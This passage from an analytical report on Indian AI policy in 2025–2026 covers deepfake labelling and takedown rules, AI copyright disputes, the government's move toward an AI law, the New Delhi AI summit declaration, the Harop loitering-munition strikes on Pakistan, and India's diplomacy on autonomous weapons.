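Prominent victims can also sue, though most victims of fraud cannot afford to. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament, complained about deepfakes of himself, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals. In August the Bombay High Court told platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely accused the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family of impropriety. Nadkarni's August 2026 column reports that the court also asked why platforms had no effective process that would spare victims a lawsuit.

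The committee's list of laws has other gaps. For biased recruitment tools, the committee named statutes on disability, transgender rights, wages, and caste and tribe. None of these would cover a tool that marked down applicants with Muslim names.

### Can voluntary measures work?

The obvious objection to voluntary measures is that only careful companies will adopt them. The committee admitted that such measures lack legal force. It hoped that audits, published test results, parliamentary hearings and criticism from competitors would pressure companies, and it suggested rewards such as government certificates and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity.

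The committee's main reply was that voluntary measures are a first step. Regulators could see which ones worked and later make some of them mandatory "as the industry matures". This would be a reasonable way to write good rules if the committee had said who would judge the results and when, but it didn't, and it gave no test of maturity. It suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule in the next 9–12 months, but the government was already planning a law before that period ended.

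The committee expected sector regulators to do most of the enforcement, and the Reserve Bank has been the most active. In early June 2026 it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their vulnerability to cyber risks from frontier AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on model risk, which would also cover AI systems that lenders buy from outside companies.

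Other sectors rely on less binding rules. The medical research council has ethical guidelines for AI, and the telecom standards body has a voluntary standard for testing fairness. The courts have had to make some of their own rules. In July 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because the orders relied on fake, AI-generated precedents. It also told the Bar Council to set up a committee on disciplining lawyers who cite such precedents.

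### The binding rules on synthetic content

MeitY made an exception to its voluntary approach for deepfakes. In October 2025, it published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which govern intermediaries. It issued the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

They apply to "synthetically generated information". This means audio or visual content that someone has created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for genuine. Routine editing, such as colour correction, is exempt, and so are documents and teaching materials made in good faith. The main duties are these:

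- Services that let users create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies its origin. They must not let users remove either.
- Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people who upload content whether it is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label what is.
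- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, instead of 36. For complaints about intimate images or impersonation they have two hours, instead of 24.

The October draft had a broader definition and would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. MeitY dropped the fixed size. The shorter removal deadlines were not in the draft, so companies and the public had no chance to comment on them. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government press office's summary of the policy, presents the deadlines as a remedy for harm from AI-generated content, but they also apply to unlawful content unrelated to AI.

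Labels will help viewers recognise AI-generated material from law-abiding users of commercial tools, but they will not stop phone fraudsters, who can run open models on their own computers and have no reason to label the results. Ravindran's committee had warned that malicious users could bypass watermarks and that tracing content could threaten privacy. It had asked for experts to develop and rigorously test standards, but MeitY issued the final rules only three months later.

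The two-hour deadline is easier to defend, because intimate images spread quickly and a platform can usually recognise them. The three-hour deadline is riskier, because a platform that receives a government notice about a political video has almost no time to judge whether the video is unlawful, and deleting it is the safe choice. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected to the rules on similar grounds.

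Faster removal also depends on someone noticing the content. In the summer of 2026, MeitY sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on its platforms. According to Nadkarni, researchers later reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing. A Meta executive expressed the company's regret to Vaishnaw.

### Copyright

Indian copyright law allows "fair dealing" with a work for a few purposes, including private use and research. Ravindran's committee read this as excluding commercial use, which would leave many kinds of AI training without legal cover. It favoured an exception for text and data mining, with protection for copyright holders, but left the details to a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade.

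In December 2025 that department published a working paper that proposed a different solution. AI developers would receive a compulsory licence to train on any work they could lawfully access. Authors and publishers could not refuse, but a central body would collect royalties for them. A second paper, on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, was still overdue in October 2026.

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant interim relief to the news agency ANI, which had sued OpenAI for using its reports to train ChatGPT. The court provisionally found that storing the reports for training counted as fair dealing, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT substantially reproduced them. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge also held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required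 licences from many sources.

That argument works better against negotiating with every publisher than against the department's plan, under which developers would deal with a single body. But if the ruling stands, companies will see little reason to agree to pay royalties for something they can already do for free. ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge in effect applied the looser American doctrine of fair use. In September the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

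### The change of course

Ravindran's committee had proposed a small group to coordinate AI policy, under the Principal Scientific Adviser and with the main regulators as members. MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in April 2026, but with a different structure. Vaishnaw chairs it and his junior minister is vice-chair. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the scientific adviser as an ordinary member. The Reserve Bank, the competition authority, the other regulators, and the home and foreign ministries have no seats.

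AIGEG must also study AI's effect on jobs and sort uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer, an economic task that the committee had not proposed. Combining this with regulation makes some sense, since a government that expects a tool to put many people out of work may want to introduce it slowly. But the ministry that promotes AI now leads the body that decides how to restrain it, and that body does not include the regulators that know most about enforcement. A separate committee of experts advises the group.

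Within weeks, officials expected AIGEG to press for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI services in India. One official said that companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws" (Aryan 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In June, Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in July that existing law had handled early problems such as deepfakes but might no longer be enough (Free Press Journal, *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI*). On 9 July he said that drafting would begin.

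The government's difficulties with the old Act support their case. In the same month, a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The junior minister replied that the answer depended on the service and what the system did. More than two years after the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi, the government still had no general rule.

Without an AI law, MeitY has continued to stretch the rules on intermediaries. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames in June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action, and asked it to delay the launch in India. Usernames have nothing to do with AI, but critics asked whether MeitY was using the threat to a platform's legal protection to require approval before launch. The permission advisory had used the same threat for that purpose. A statute could at least define when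 the ministry may demand a delay and how a company can appeal.

On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month that would put safety first and also cover skills and inclusion. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he described deepfakes as a particular danger. Deepfakes are a weak reason for a new law, since they are the one AI harm for which MeitY already had binding rules. The cyber risks that worried the Reserve Bank are a stronger reason, because neither the Governance Guidelines nor the synthetic-content rules require developers to test what their models can do.

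Vaishnaw has not abandoned the earlier approach. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for "a techno-legal solution" and gave industry the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. A law that followed this approach might do little more than make some of the voluntary measures compulsory.

The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay. There was international concern about AI and encryption at the time. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to them.

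MeitY understandably wanted to take such news into account, but that is a poor reason to postpone a consultation, which seeks views without committing the government to anything. New capabilities will keep arriving while officials revise the text. Parliament could decide who must test models, who must report failures and who may order a company to stop, and leave the technical thresholds to rules that the ministry can update. Even then, companies' first duties might not take effect for years, as has happened under the Data Protection Act.

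## 2023 to 2026: the AI summits, the Harop strikes and the talks on autonomous weapons

While MeitY moved from voluntary guidelines towards a law at home, India's diplomats argued for voluntary commitments abroad, on both civilian AI and weapons.

India took part in every global AI summit before it hosted one. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. A month later it hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a 29-member forum, in New Delhi, and steered the discussion towards farming and poorer countries' access to computing. India attended the Seoul summit in May 2024. In February 2025 Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and India offered to host the next one. The United States and Britain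 refused to sign the Paris statement.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Its declaration has seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under each theme it mentions one or more initiatives, such as a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a network of scientific institutions. The participants mostly "take note of" these initiatives, which means they acknowledge them without promising to act. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not require the countries that endorsed it to share chips or datasets.

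Some of the initiatives could still be useful. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is meant to collect tools, tests and good practice for anyone to adapt, which would help a government that has no safety institute of its own. Its value will depend on who pays to maintain it, and the declaration names no funder.

The passage on security is the weakest part. It says that "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, policies "that enable innovation" and a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" are important. It does not mention dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control. India had agreed to much stronger language at Bletchley, when models were far less capable.

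Published counts of the endorsers differ. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 countries and international organisations. An official copy of the text lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, for a total of 89. The total later rose to 91, which also includes organisations. The likeliest explanation is that some governments signed late, since the text itself came out a day later than expected.

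The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. This was a diplomatic success for India after the American refusal in Paris, but the declaration required very little of the countries that endorsed it. American policy had not softened, and in his speech at the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology.

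The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Indian and foreign AI companies signed voluntarily. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity
- to improve how they test their systems in under-represented languages and cultures, especially those of developing countries

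Both commitments are worthwhile. Usage data would help India's AI Governance and Economic Group with its work on employment. Better testing in Indian languages would also help safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Odia. But the companies choose what to publish and which languages to test. At Seoul, leading developers had promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and the New Delhi commitments did not build on that promise.

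Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Brakel's criticism fits the text better, because the voluntary commitments cover usage data and languages, and would leave out the risks he listed even if they became binding.

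India got the two things it most wanted from the week, a large international gathering on its own terms and a long list of investment pledges. Some policymakers told Nolan that the gathering often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

### The Harop strikes

The declaration does not mention military AI. Nine months before the summit, India had attacked Pakistan's air defences with loitering munitions, which circle over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it.

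On 7 May 2025, India began Operation Sindoor with strikes on what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Two weeks earlier, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 8 May the Indian defence ministry said that its forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan that morning and had "neutralised" one at Lahore. It called this a response to Pakistani drones and missiles overnight. The statement did not name the weapon, but a government account a week later said loitering munitions had destroyed radars and missile systems.

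Pakistan identified the weapon as the Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Pakistan's military spokesman said its forces had shot down 12, and raised the number to 25 later that day. He admitted that one had hit a military target near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and damaging equipment. Pakistan denied carrying out the overnight attack that India gave as its reason for the strikes.

Photographs of wreckage support identifying the drones as Harops, and both governments reported a hit at or near Lahore. Both also had reason to exaggerate their success, and public evidence does not establish how many Harops India launched, which radars they destroyed, or how many Pakistan shot down.

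The Harop developed from an older Israeli weapon, the Harpy, which attacks radars without further instructions after launch. A radar must transmit pulses to detect anything, and each type of radar has a characteristic pulse frequency and rhythm. The Harpy's receiver picks up these pulses and compares them with a stored library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, the Harpy follows the signal to its source. The crew can escape the attack by switching the radar off, but the missiles that depend on it then cannot find their targets, which may be enough for the attacker.

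Unlike the Harpy, the Harop has a camera and a radio link to its operator. According to the manufacturer, the operator watches the video, chooses the target and approves the attack. Until shortly before impact, the operator can abort the dive and send the weapon back to circling. The camera lets it attack a radar that has stopped transmitting, or a target that never transmitted. Some published descriptions also give the Harop a fully autonomous anti-radar mode like the Harpy's. Neither government has said which mode India used on 8 May, so the strikes do not prove that a machine chose the targets.

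The Harop strikes are also not proof of AI in the current sense, because comparing a signal with a library of known signals needs no machine learning, and engineers had automated it decades ago. This matters for the treaty talks because a rule written only for advanced AI could miss a weapon that selects its own targets with much simpler software.

Claims about AI were more common for Akashteer, the Indian army's air-defence network, which state-owned Bharat Electronics built under a March 2023 contract. Akashteer combines reports from many radars into one picture of the sky and sends it to control rooms and to gun and missile crews. Crews can then see aircraft that their own radar cannot detect, and are less likely to shoot down friendly ones. Indian press reports called the system "AI-powered". The government's description of it as an automated control and reporting system is more informative.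 Machine learning can merge radar tracks and rank threats, but so can older methods, and the government has published too little to show which Akashteer uses.

The government also said that Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile on the night of 9–10 May. At a briefing on 10 May, the Indian military acknowledged limited damage at four air bases, which is hard to reconcile with the government's claim.

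### The defence ministry's AI programme

The defence ministry set up its AI bodies in 2019, five years before the IndiaAI Mission. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets policy for the armed forces. The Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) supports projects and has had a budget of ₹100 crore a year, about a ninth of what the IndiaAI Mission planned to spend each year on computing. That budget understates military spending on AI, because the services also use their ordinary budgets to buy equipment that contains AI. In July 2022 the ministry launched 75 AI products for uses including surveillance, logistics and translation.

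In October 2024 India introduced the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for military AI. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a paper from the defence ministry-funded think tank MP-IDSA, describes it as a risk-based method of assessing reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and calls it a welcome step.

These are mostly the values of civilian AI ethics, and they fit some military systems better than others. Fairness and privacy matter for software that sorts intelligence about people. For a weapon that targets radars, the important measure is how often it mistakes one signal for another, which falls under reliability. ETAI is guidance for developers and the armed forces, so it gives outsiders no way to check whether a weapon has passed. At a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, India's ambassador, Charanjeet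 Singh, nevertheless offered ETAI as a model for international discussions, NDTV reported. He said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines".

### India's votes at the United Nations

Since 2023, Austria and other states have brought an annual resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The resolutions are not binding, but they put pressure on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. India's vote changed each year from 2023 to 2025:

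| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | In favour |

In 2023 only Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia joined India in voting against the First Committee's draft resolution on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2026 resolution won more support than the previous one, with 163 states in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that total does not show how India voted.

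India's explanations suggest that its votes in the table depended on what each resolution said, rather than on growing support for a treaty. In November 2024, India objected that "parallel mandates and processes" duplicated the CCW's work. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), that year's resolution ordered talks in New York open to all states. India also voted against a paragraph that it thought used contentious concepts, and against one on human rights law and international criminal law.

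The sponsors of the 2025 resolution conceded at least as much as India did. Their text dropped the order for further talks in New York. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and asked the CCW's members to finish their work there "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this a modest approach and expressed disappointment that the resolution did not demand immediate negotiations. In its explanation of November 2025, India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum.

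India's objection to human rights law did not change. In 2025 it abstained on the paragraph about that law, and when explaining its vote on a separate resolution on military AI that month, it said that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts". International humanitarian law, the law of war, allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters so long as they distinguish them from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whereas human rights law generally allows the state to kill only as a last resort.

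### Human judgement and human control

In September 2025 the CCW's group of experts considered a draft that would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. India pointed out that the group had accepted "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023, but had never accepted the two together. It wanted the group to agree on what the combined phrase meant first, though it did not reject the phrase outright. India's proposed meaning was that the phrase "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation" and that decisions at the design, programming and mission-planning stages could satisfy it.

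If a weapon like the Harop ran in an autonomous anti-radar mode, engineers would decide which signals go into its library, and a commander would choose where and when it searches. India's interpretation might require no further human decisions. If the crew moved the radar into a residential street after the launch, the weapon would still attack, because the signal would still match. An operator watching the video could see the houses and abort, but the commander who planned the mission the day before would have known nothing about them.

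A commander can reduce this danger by keeping the area small and the time short. Continuous approval is not practical for every weapon, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire. India's request for a list of the factors that determine "context" is therefore reasonable. India also claims that earlier decisions can suffice, but this is true only with limits on place, time and type of target, and its statement proposed none.

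Supporters of a treaty want those limits in law. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". MP-IDSA lists India among the countries that want to retain such control, and advises India to build human-in-the-loop controls into its prototypes. That advice is stricter than the position India's diplomats took in Geneva.

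### Why India prefers the CCW

India argues that the CCW has the right members and expertise. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024) explains that the main military powers take part and that many of them oppose a parallel process. India chaired the expert group in 2017 and helped it develop the eleven guiding principles of 2019, one of which is that humanitarian law applies to all weapons. India would like a political declaration based on those principles and would leave any binding treaty for later. But it has not joined the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023 or endorsed the call to action from a summit in the Netherlands that year.

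The CCW decides by consensus, so India can block any rule. It has strong military reasons to want this veto. Autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and they suit remote, mountainous borders. MP-IDSA adds that India has two nuclear-armed rivals as neighbours, and that one of them, China, is investing heavily in military AI. India has long refused to join treaties that it thinks would restrain it more than other countries, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on anti-personnel mines.

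Treaty supporters answer that the CCW has achieved so little because it requires consensus. Stop Killer Robots argues that states already agree on enough to start negotiating: a ban on some autonomous weapons, regulation of the rest, and many of the elements of human control. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the CCW expert group's draft.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India would bind few of the countries most likely to build them, but it could still influence countries that do not join. India has never joined the mine ban treaty, yet it attends the members' meetings as an observer and maintains a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. The treaty may not have caused the moratorium, but India's example shows that a state can accept part of a norm without accepting all of it.

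Definitions have caused as much trouble as the choice of forum. Bhatt and Bharadwaj report that in 2018 China described autonomous weapons as fully autonomous systems that nobody can stop once they are deployed. In 2022 Russia described them as future weapons that did not yet exist. A ban based on China's definition would not cover the Harop, because its operator can abort an attack, and one based on Russia's would exclude it because it already exists. In 2021 eleven mostly Latin American states proposed a broader definition, covering any weapon that identifies and engages targets without human intervention, which would include the Harpy.

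At expert talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with that text. Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the members held the whole week's talks informally. Early on the last morning, the 128 parties agreed to spend two years on what the conference president, Julien Thoni, called "the elaboration of an international instrument". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he told AFP some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

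The wording leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or a declaration. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the members had also dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The members must adopt the result by consensus. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, and Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

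The new mandate was close to ideal for India. It keeps the work in the CCW, preserves every member's veto and leaves the political declaration that India favours as a possible result. A year earlier, India had described the group's task as drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Russia and the United States took most of the blame for weakening the mandate.

The arrangement lasts only until the end of 2028. Deen reports that if the talks fail, the states that want a treaty may negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. India would then have to choose between joining negotiations in which it had no veto and letting other countries write the rules.
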